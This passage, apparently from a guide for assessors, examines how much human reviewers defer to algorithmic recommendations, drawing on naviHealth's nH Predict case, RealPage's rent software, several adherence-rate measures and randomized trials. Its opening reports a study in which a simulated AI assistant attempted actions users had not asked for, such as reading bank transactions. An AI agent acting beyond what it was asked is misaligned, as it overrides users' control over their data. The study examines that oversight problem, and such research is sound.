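Yan (2026) tested standing instructions directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Another group approved or refused each action individually.

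The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Some of this group joined after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants reported a strong sense of control whichever system they used, so an assessor learns little by asking users whether they feel in charge.

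It is more useful to check what the reviewer did with each of the last fifty recommendations that exceeded the limits, how long the review took, and what information the reviewer had besides the recommendation. If the reviewer approved each one within seconds, the landlord has only moved the routine approvals to a different person.

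## Find out what refusing costs the user: nursing-home stays

Someone who reads every recommendation carefully may still accept a bad one if they could lose a good appraisal or their job for refusing it. An assessor has to look for that risk in performance goals, staff records and caseloads, because it won't show up on the screen or in the supplier's contract. The fullest public example is naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for American health insurers.

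Most of what outsiders know about naviHealth's staff targets comes from articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in 2023 in STAT, a health news site. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the articles. The reporters used internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, disputes their conclusions and is fighting a proposed class action over the same practices.

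### From a prediction to a payment decision

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private, taxpayer-funded alternative to traditional Medicare for older and disabled Americans. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of three days. A Medicare Advantage insurer can stop paying sooner if it decides that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria.

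The company's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of 6 million, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. Ross and Herman describe a case manager entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and trouble swallowing. The tool estimated a stay of 17 days.

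That figure is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this man needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that past stays also depended on family support and on whether patients could afford to remain. If some left because their money ran out, the tool will count their early departures as normal recoveries.

naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, in return for a share of any savings. Its customers included UnitedHealthcare, Humana and several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans, so it had a financial interest in shorter stays across much of the market. In May 2020 Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought the company in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. For UnitedHealthcare's patients, the supplier and the deploying organisation now had the same owner.

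Case managers, whom the company also calls care coordinators, are mostly nurses and therapists. They collect the medical records, run nH Predict and talk to the patient and the nursing home. Physicians called medical directors make the final decision to stop paying. According to sworn statements filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a case manager can approve more days but cannot deny them, and refers doubtful cases to a physician.

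The case manager is therefore the user who can most easily reject the predicted date, by approving a longer stay. The physician sees only the cases the case manager has not approved.

### What the targets left room for

In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated, and for 2023 it cut that margin to under 1%. STAT found the 2023 target in a document listing one case manager's performance goals and in a presentation of monthly results to a larger group of staff. The case managers covered in the presentation met the target early in the year and missed it in the summer.

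The target applied to the total for all of a manager's patients. If nH Predict allots ten patients 100 days between them, they can stay for 101 days in total. A manager who keeps one patient five days longer must make up four days by discharging some of the other nine early. Under the 3% target, the manager would have had to make up only two.

The case manager with the 17-day patient had 27 patients. If each had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% allowance would be about four and a half days shared among all of them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay nH Predict estimated at 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Covering those 16 days would take more than three times the whole allowance.

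The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks, because the 2023 document counted "short stays", which the 2022 document did not mention. These stays end early because the patient goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If a patient with a 17-day estimate returns to hospital on day three, the manager can use the remaining 14 days for other patients. That makes the target easier to meet, but it also means a medical setback can improve the manager's figures.

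A manager can also miss the target by chance. Suppose 40 of a manager's patients leave in a month, each with a 17-day estimate, and actual stays vary around the estimates with a standard deviation of eight days. Even if nH Predict is right on average and the manager gives every patient exactly the time they need, the total will exceed the 1% allowance in about 45% of months. Across the company's 1,500 or so case managers, the variation would almost entirely cancel out. A 1% target could therefore make sense for the whole company but still be a poor way to judge one manager, who would often have to explain missing it.

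### The company's reply

naviHealth's spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If case managers missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons. They would not apply it to an individual patient's care or use it alone to judge an employee. UnitedHealth said that physicians made every decision to deny coverage, and based it on Medicare's criteria.

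There are good reasons to track how long patients stay. Nursing homes spent decades increasing their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. Most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. One former case manager supported using the algorithm for that reason, and several other former employees found it helpful for understanding what patients were likely to need. A target for the total across patients lets some stay longer, provided the tool overestimates about as often as it underestimates. Optum staff reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care on average, but that saving does not by itself show that patients recovered just as well.

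The former employees complained mainly about what happened when they disagreed with the tool. They said supervisors asked why particular patients had stayed past their dates and what the case manager could have done differently. If employees repeatedly tried to extend care, managers questioned whether they needed retraining. For cases where a nursing home said a patient could not leave safely, a training document suggested the reply "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

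These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the target did not apply to individual patients. A manager whose patients' stays add up to more than the target can only reduce the total by shortening someone's stay.

The claim that the target was one measure among several is better supported. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, told STAT that she had missed the length-of-stay target, other goals and paperwork deadlines. She blamed her caseload for the missed deadlines. Her dismissal is therefore weak evidence that missing the length-of-stay target was enough to get someone fired. But a measure can strongly affect an employee without being decisive, especially if the employee is already behind on others.

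A heavy workload also makes it harder to disagree with the prediction. The manager with 27 patients had recently handled as many as 40, and said it was impossible to process every case correctly. A patient who stays past the predicted date remains on the manager's list and needs another review, which leaves less time for other cases.

Appeals could also count against case managers. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Patients who appealed typically stayed several days longer, which would also hurt the manager's length-of-stay figures. A patient who went home too early and never appealed would improve both her appeal count and her length-of-stay figures. naviHealth says it may ask about appeals to understand unresolved problems and improve its service.

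STAT's sources are a handful of former employees from a company with about 2,000 case managers and similar reviewers, and people who leave unhappily may not be typical. The documents support their account that there was a target and that it was tracked monthly, and the company does not deny either. What happened to employees who missed the target is still in dispute, and staff records could largely settle that.

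### Does the physician's signature solve the problem?

In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group argued that the performance measures for case managers were irrelevant because only physicians can deny coverage. That argument overlooks how cases reach the physicians.

Suppose 20 patients have reached their predicted dates. Without a target, the case manager approves more days for 15 and refers five to the physician, who ends payment for four of them. With a target, the manager refers ten. If the physician denies the same proportion, payment ends for eight patients instead of four, even though the physician never looks at nH Predict. A careful physician would notice that the extra five still qualified and approve them. The company's defence therefore depends on how carefully physicians review the cases.

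The evidence is mixed on whether medical directors review each case independently. The company says that new directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training and that each reviews patients' clinical information individually. But when employees complained in 2021 that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to internal messages that STAT saw. Some of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints. In 2026 naviHealth had about 122 full-time-equivalent medical directors, about one for every twelve case managers working on continued stays. The directors also handled requests for admission. An assessor would need to know how long the directors spend on each case.

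Physicians have also cited the tool. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The case shows that a physician can make the final decision and still rely on the tool. It is weak evidence of how physicians later treated UnitedHealthcare's patients, because it is a single case that involved a different insurer and happened before Optum bought naviHealth.

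UnitedHealth Group says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny requests for admission. But in a sworn statement, the company described a workflow, dating back to 2019, in which staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred such a request to a physician. naviHealth stopped doing this in May 2023. An assessor should ask why staff ran the report then if the physician had no use for it.

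The tool also influences when someone considers ending a patient's stay. The company acknowledges that case managers use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews, although they can choose other dates. Former employees said naviHealth told them to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the tool predicted. If a case manager schedules a review for day 17 instead of day 20, the insurer gets a chance to stop paying three days earlier.

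### The Senate report and the Lokken lawsuit

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers denied care after hospital stays. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

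That is what one would expect if naviHealth was pressing its staff to cut costs, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from nH Predict or from the targets, because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and rules. One current and one former employee told STAT that, until November 2023, frontline reviewers had to send most requests for rehabilitation from permanent nursing-home residents straight to a physician, who usually denied them. Such a rule could have raised the denial rate even without an algorithm, though naviHealth disputed the employees' description.

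UnitedHealth Group also points out that the Senate investigation covered other tools, including a proposed one to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use such a tool to correct weak denials before sending them, or to find the patients least likely to appeal. An assessor who comes across one should therefore ask what staff do with the flags.

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken, a Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and his coverage ended while he was still receiving care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurer's contract with its members, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’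 Motion* (2026), the members' lawyers argue that people overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised.

This question is narrower than the one an assessor faces. The company could prove that a clinician made every decision, and perhaps win on that point, without showing that clinicians were free to disagree with the tool.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has nevertheless treated staff incentives as relevant. On 9 March 2026 it ordered the company to produce records from November 2017 onward on performance evaluation, pay and discipline for case managers and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital. It rejected the argument that case managers' records were irrelevant, but refused to extend the order to all naviHealth employees. Because the records start before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict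 in July 2019, they allow a comparison of staff incentives before and after.

The case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026, neither side had yet questioned any witnesses under oath, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). The company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents people from using such lawsuits to challenge prices that a regulator has approved. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed on 1 September (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company denied nearly all the allegations. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In its September ruling, the court invited the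 parties to propose later deadlines.

### Which records to request

The March order is a good starting point for assessing similar arrangements. The court did not make the company hand over nH Predict's source code or data, but an assessor doesn't need either to find out what happens to users who refuse a recommendation.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Performance goals and appraisal forms for each year | Whether following the tool is a goal, how much it counts, and when the threshold changed |
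| Bonus and pay-rise formulas, including those for supervisors and final reviewers | How much money each person loses if users refuse more often |
| Warnings, retraining, performance plans and dismissals | Whether people who refused more often fared worse, and what reason their manager gave |
| Supervisors' dashboards, messages and meeting notes | Whether supervisors question individual refusals, and whether they ever question an acceptance |
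| Caseloads and time spent on each case | Whether users have time to argue for an exception, and whether final reviewers have time to read it |
| Training material and scripts | What the organisation teaches users to do when they disagree with the tool |
| Requests for exceptions and their results, by user and reviewer | How often a refusal succeeds, and whether users have stopped trying |
| Appeals and complaints, by user | Whether an affected person's challenge counts against the user |
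| The supplier's fees and forecasts of savings | Who earns more when users follow the tool |
| Minutes of any internal AI review board | Whether anyone examined the effect of the targets on staff |

Besides the official personnel files, the assessor should ask for managers' notes and emails, and should ask early, before anyone deletes them. According to one of UnitedHealth Group's sworn statements, its personnel files exclude managers' notes and generally don't give the reason for a dismissal beyond a broad code such as "involuntary". Someone who lost their job for approving too many long stays could look the same in those files as someone who stopped turning up.

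The company also estimated that collecting the files of its 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year. A regulator or buyer could start with a random sample of 100 clinicians, which would take about 100 hours at the same rate. The sample should include former clinicians, because those who suffered most for refusing may have left.

With these records, an assessor can compare employees who had similar patients and similar scores on everything except adherence. If those who departed from the tool's recommendations more often received lower ratings or left sooner, refusing put them at a disadvantage, regardless of the written policy. The assessor can also compare decisions before and after a change in the target. At naviHealth, the assessor could check whether case managers approved fewer days beyond the predicted date after the 1%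 target took effect, and whether their patients were any healthier than those of the year before.

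## Work out what an adherence rate shows

Comparing employees by how often they follow a tool makes sense only if the adherence rate measures something real, and suppliers can calculate that rate in ways that produce very different figures. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., alleged that landlords followed RealPage's suggested rents more than 90% of the time. RealPage responded in June 2024 that customers accepted its recommendations at "widely varying rates" far below what its critics alleged. It put the rate for new leases at less than 50%, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. A low rate helped RealPage argue that landlords made their own decisions. Cendyn advertises a 90% rate for its hotel-pricing software, presumably because customers see a high rate as a sign of good advice.

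An adherence rate, whether high or low, doesn't show who is deciding. Users may accept 95% of recommendations because they would have made nearly all the same decisions anyway. Others may accept only 45% but still shift most of their other decisions towards the tool's advice.

### What counts as following

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it, which gave an acceptance rate of 40 to 50%, according to paragraphs 73 and 74 of the government's amended complaint. But nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. RealPage could therefore claim that landlords accepted fewer than half of its recommendations, while its opponents could use the same data to claim that landlords nearly always set prices close to them.

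The wider band isn't necessarily fairer, because it can count a refusal as acceptance. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,100 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000, refusing the whole increase. The rent is still within 5% of the recommendation. The 1% rule has the same problem with smaller changes. If the software recommends $2,015, a manager who keeps the rent at $2,000 counts as accepting. To interpret the 85% figure, an assessor would need to know how often yesterday's rent was already within 5% of today's recommendation. If that happened 80% of the time, the assessor could learn little from the 85% about the software's influence.

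Adherence to medical advice is harder to measure because a clinician can follow part of it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The adherence rate is 19.5% if only full adherence counts and 76.8% if partial adherence counts too.

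An assessor should ask for the written definition of "followed" and the date of any change to it. For prices and other numbers, the full distribution of gaps between recommendations and final decisions is more useful, because the assessor can use it to calculate the adherence rate under several definitions.

### How far the advice moved the user

A small gap between the recommendation and the final decision may mean that the user moved towards the tool, or that the two were close from the start. Weight of advice separates these cases by including the user's initial judgment:

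weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

A weight of 0 means the user didn't move, and a weight of 1 means the user adopted the recommendation completely. Suppose a manager would have charged $2,000, sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,075. The weight is 75 ÷ 100, or 0.75, so the manager moved three-quarters of the way to the recommended price. But $2,075 is 1.2% below the recommendation, so RealPage's 1% rule counts it as a refusal. A second manager had already decided on $2,085 and ignores the recommendation. The weight is 0, but the rule counts the price as accepted because it is within 1% of the recommendation.

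Moving towards advice is often sensible. If the advice is independent of the user's judgment and about equally good, moving halfway towards it will usually reduce the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to move only about 30% of the way, but also a study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

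The measure is unreliable when the user's initial number is close to the tool's. It is undefined if the two numbers are the same, and if they are $5 apart, a $10 move away from the advice gives a weight of −2. Averaging can mislead too. If a manager moves the full $10 towards one recommendation but only $20 of the $200 towards another, the average weight is 0.55, although the manager nearly disregarded the only recommendation that would have changed the rent much. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which covers a forecasting experiment, notes that fitting one weight to all the decisions together gives more influence to those with large initial gaps. For this manager, that method gives about 0.10.

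The same experiment shows why one tool's record may be incomplete. When people saw advice from both a company's AI and a personal AI, they weighted the company's AI at 0.37, the personal AI at 0.28 and their own initial forecast at 0.35 in their final forecasts. A company that measured only its own tool's influence could easily mistake the rest for the employee's judgment.

Even a substantial weight may change few decisions. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their final estimates, the staff gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to their own first estimate. But the practical question is often whether the percentage is above or below a threshold, such as the 25% needed for one kind of DNA test. The staff switched to the AI's side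 of that threshold in only 67 of 560 judgments.

The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. If a pathologist's first estimate was much too high by chance, their second, two weeks later, would probably be lower and therefore closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate, even if they had ignored the AI. A second group that judged the images twice without AI would show how much of this movement happens anyway.

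### Agreement that would have happened anyway

For decisions with only a few options, such as whether to prescribe a drug, an assessor can ask how often users who disagree with the tool follow its recommendation anyway. The table shows three invented tools that each make 1,000 recommendations.

| | Users already agree | Users disagree at first | Users give way | Adherence rate | Share of disagreements in which users give way |
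|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 800 | 200 | 150 | 95% | 75% |
| Tool B | 940 | 60 | 10 | 95% | 17% |
| Tool C | 200 | 800 | 400 | 60% | 50% |

Tools A and B have the same adherence rate, but users of A give way in three out of four disagreements and users of B in one out of six. Tool C has by far the lowest adherence rate, yet its users change 400 decisions, more than users of A and B combined. An assessor should ask for both the share of disagreements in which users gave way and the number of decisions that changed. Researchers use a similar measure, the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's.

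The best real figures come from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which a judge saw a software recommendation. The software recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge had not.

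The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the recommendation's net effect on agreement. Without the recommendation, the judge would have disagreed with the software in 30.1% of cases, so the judge gave way in about 19% of disagreements (5.6 ÷ 30.1). The true figure could plausibly be between about 6% and 32%, because the trial had fewer than 2,000 cases. If seeing the recommendation sometimes pushed the judge away from it, the judge gave way somewhat more often than the net figure. The software probably changed the decision in about one case in eighteen, though someone who saw only the 75.5% could easily conclude that it was deciding three cases in four.

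This modest effect fits the wider evidence on courts. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that AI aids for judges have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Courts may be unusual, though, because judges are used to defending their independence and don't usually have a supplier's account manager asking why they disagreed with a recommendation.

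A high adherence rate doesn't prove that users have stopped thinking, since they may have recognised that the tool was right. Telling the difference depends on knowing which recommendations they rejected.

### Which recommendations the rate includes

Auto-acceptance can raise an adherence rate without any user agreeing to a recommendation. Suppose software carries out 700 of 1,000 recommendations automatically, and users review the other 300 and accept half. The overall adherence rate is 85%, but the rate for the recommendations users reviewed is 50%.

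Ignored alerts raise a similar problem. If doctors accept 300 of 1,000 alerts, override 100 and ignore 600, their acceptance rate is 75% of the alerts they answered but only 30% of all alerts. A supplier that relies on HL7's feedback messages, which leave out ignored alerts, can easily end up with the higher figure. But counting every ignored alert as a refusal would also be wrong. Penda's managers recognised that a clinician who left a red alert unresolved might not have seen or read it, or might have deliberately rejected it (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). High override rates for clinical alerts can be just as hard to interpret.

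Some tools repeat the same advice. While testing its tool, Penda found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups. Suppose a doctor refuses a recommendation twice and gives in the third time. The adherence rate is 33% if the supplier counts every alert, but 100% if it counts only the last response, which leaves out the two refusals.

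Averages can hide large differences between users. If nine managers accept everything and one refuses everything, the rate is 90%, the same as if each manager had refused one recommendation in ten. At Penda, most clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved as the study went on, but those with the highest rates of unresolved alerts got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspected that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

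An average can also hide differences between types of recommendation. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge followed 89% of the recommendations they saw for release without a deposit, but only 52% of those for cash bail. A defendant marked for cash bail was therefore much more likely to get an independent decision than the overall rate of 75.5% suggests. An assessor should ask for separate rates by user, type of recommendation and group of affected people.

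The rate can also rise because the tool has learned from the user. Suppose a manager refuses every rent above $2,000 until the software stops recommending them. The adherence rate climbs to 100%, even though the manager decided the limit. An assessor can check for this by running last year's version of the tool on this year's cases and comparing its recommendations with the current version's.

Users also learn from the tool. At the start of Penda's study, the tool's first check found a serious problem in 45% of visits by clinicians who could see its alerts. By the end, that share had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45 to 50% for clinicians who couldn't see them. The clinicians who saw alerts had apparently learned to avoid some problems before the tool pointed them out. An adherence rate doesn't measure this influence, because a problem the clinician has already avoided triggers no alert.

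A tool can improve decisions without users following it more closely. *Better Together?* (2025) examined an experiment that gave some child-protection workers access to an algorithm's risk scores. Outcomes improved, but the workers did not shift their investigations towards children with higher scores. They used other information to choose better cases. A low adherence rate in that experiment would have been poor evidence that the algorithm had no effect.

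### Estimating what users would have done alone

An ordinary log shows what users did after seeing the advice, so an assessor needs another way to find out what they would have done without it.

The simplest method is to ask users for their own answer before they see the tool's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had participants make a prediction, see the AI's and then make a final one. A property manager could likewise enter a rent before the software displays its own. The assessor can then calculate both the weight of advice (how far the manager moved toward the software's rent) and the share of disagreements in which the manager gave way.

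Recording users' initial judgments takes time, but the organisation can do it for a sample of recommendations. If a user gets 50 recommendations a day and each judgment takes 20 seconds to record, recording them all would take nearly 17 minutes a day. Recording a random one in twenty would take less than a minute. This raises little ethical objection because everyone still gets the advice, but the organisation should leave out emergencies where a delay could hurt someone.

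The main weakness is that users may not give a sincere first answer. A user who knows the advice will appear in a few seconds may enter a careless guess and then seem to defer to the tool. Another may feel committed to a written answer and stick to it. A user with an adherence target may enter whatever they expect the tool to recommend. The organisation should therefore keep individual first answers away from managers.

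Another method is to hide the advice in a random selection of cases, as the Wisconsin researchers did. The tool still calculates and stores each recommendation, so an assessor can check how often users reach the same decision without seeing it. This doesn't interrupt users, and they have no chance to adjust a first answer.

However, people who have used a tool for a long time may not return to their old way of deciding when its advice is hidden for one case. Suppose people who have never used the tool make the decision it would recommend 70% of the time, while experienced users do so 90% of the time when they see the advice and 85% when they don't. Hiding the advice from experienced users would suggest that the tool raises agreement by 5 percentage points, when the full effect is 20. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi,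 2026) shows that withholding advice case by case gives biased estimates when users come to rely on the tool more, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) similarly found that the way an experiment distributes cases among judges can make the effect of advice look too small.

In Wisconsin, the researchers tested whether the judge's earlier cases affected later decisions. They found no sign of this, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the original analysis, had also found that showing the judge the recommendation had little overall effect on decisions. Both results could understate the software's influence if the judge was gradually absorbing its approach.

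Withholding advice at random also means that chance affects how an organisation treats people. Some Wisconsin defendants probably faced cash bail, or avoided it, because of whether the judge was shown the advice. This is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps. Hiding a warning about a drug allergy is much harder to defend, so a hospital should always show its most serious warnings. The estimate will then cover only the remaining advice.

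Giving people the tool at different times, in random order, avoids much of the problem with experienced users. Penda did something close to this in early 2025, when it gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other clinicians' notes but hid the results from them. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues also randomized clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who had the tool for only some patients could hardly keep it from affecting how they treated the rest.

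Penda tracked the percentage of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, it counted the visits that would have ended that way. At first the figure was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The figure fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for those who couldn't.

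That difference combines the effects of the alerts, the faster software and the encouragement. To find out how much the encouragement mattered, Penda would have needed another group of clinicians who saw the same alerts but received no coaching or rankings. An assessor worried about pressure from a supplier should ask for that comparison.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a fuller design in which some users always have the tool, some never do, some gain it at different times and some lose it at different times. Comparing people who have just gained the tool with those who have never had it shows its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new ones shows the effect of getting used to it. Comparing people who have just lost it with those who never had it shows whether it has changed how they decide alone. Such experiments are rare. Only 51 of the 274 trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt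 with changes in users' behaviour over time.

The design needs many users who have little influence on one another. Doctors in the same clinic may discuss what they have learned from the tool. This problem is worse with rents, because a landlord without the software may respond to higher rents next door. A landlord testing pricing software should therefore compare buildings in different cities.

Delaying a useful tool also has an ethical downside. iAfrica reported that two patients died during Penda's first study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. But Penda was introducing the tool gradually, and its ethics committee did not require extra consent from patients, partly because the study did not change the care they would otherwise have received. The later trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2%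 of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. That makes the delay easier to justify, though the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. Taking a tool away from experienced users may be riskier than delaying it, because they may have lost some of the skill needed to work without it.

A court or regulator investigating past decisions can't run these experiments, but it can run the tool on cases from before the organisation adopted it and count how often the old decisions match the recommendations. If landlords accepted 45% of the software's recommended rents, finding that 40% of their old rents were within 1% of its recommendations would suggest it had little influence, while finding that only 10% were would suggest it had a lot. The comparison is rough because the market or the staff may have changed, so it works best on cases from shortly before adoption.

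## Test whether users reject the right recommendations

Measuring how much a tool changes its users' decisions doesn't show whether those changes were right. A manager who accepts the tool's recommendation in three disagreements out of four has decided well if the tool was right in those three and wrong in the fourth. Discernment is the ability to reject bad recommendations while accepting good ones. A supplier that pushes users to follow more of its recommendations is in effect claiming that they don't have enough discernment, and studies of real businesses give that claim some support.

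### The case for encouraging adherence

The clearest evidence comes from an American chain that sells car parts. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal, and the buyers in charge of stock rejected more than half of its choices. Two business professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, had the company honour those overrides in some stores and ignore them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

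Managers at the fashion retailer Zara overrode software that recommended prices for clearance sales. Their old rule of thumb was to cut a price when the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software aimed to maximize revenue, even if some stock went unsold, and it raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software's recommendations. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted only 61.0% of recommended prices, and franchise managers accepted 46.4% (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*).

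In many of the overrides, managers cut a price that the software would have left unchanged. Each extra week the stock was likely to last made an override about one percentage point more likely, which suggests that managers were still trying to sell everything. If so, they had a poor reason to reject advice on maximising revenue.

Zara then raised adherence without setting a target. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue score, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's score from the same week a year earlier, and adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recommend helping managers understand the tool instead of imposing adherence or monitoring them. Revenue scores were higher in 2013 than in 2010, but Zara changed the display for everyone at once, so something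 else may have contributed.

Hotel managers had a different problem. They rarely got round to changing prices. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examined nearly 6 million daily records from nine hotels that took advice from an independent pricing company. The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. When they did change it, they chose exactly the recommended price 84% of the time.

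The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much profit the hotels lost by setting the wrong prices. Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced that loss by only 1 to 2%. Letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that improvement would have come from changing prices more often. No hotel tried full automation during the study, so these figures depend on the model.

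These results, and a similar one that Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in hiring, are evidence against treating every override as a sign of healthy independence. But the researchers measured the company's revenue or profit, not its customers' welfare. Franchise managers at Zara set a lower price than the software recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%, so many of the overrides that worried Zara gave shoppers lower prices. A regulator acting for tenants or patients can't assume that an override is a mistake just because it costs the deploying organisation money.

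The hotel study also gives a reason to distrust pressure from a supplier. In the model, the supplier exaggerates its recommendations because busy managers are more likely to act on a large change. By the best estimate, recommended changes were 1.2 times as large as the supplier's information justified. Suppose the software recommends raising a €100 room to €112 when its information supports only €110. A manager who sets the price at €110 has made the better decision, but RealPage's 1% rule would count that decision as a refusal. Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded and did not have access to the algorithm.

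### When users knew better

For products new to the market, the car-parts buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for those products, but the buyers could ask their contacts at parts manufacturers what was selling. The overrides still reduced profit overall because the vast majority of the products were older ones. A single adherence target for all products would have corrected the buyers' mistakes on older parts but also lost their good judgment on new ones.

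Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another large experiment with Dayton Steele at a spare-parts chain. This time merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, published in 2025.

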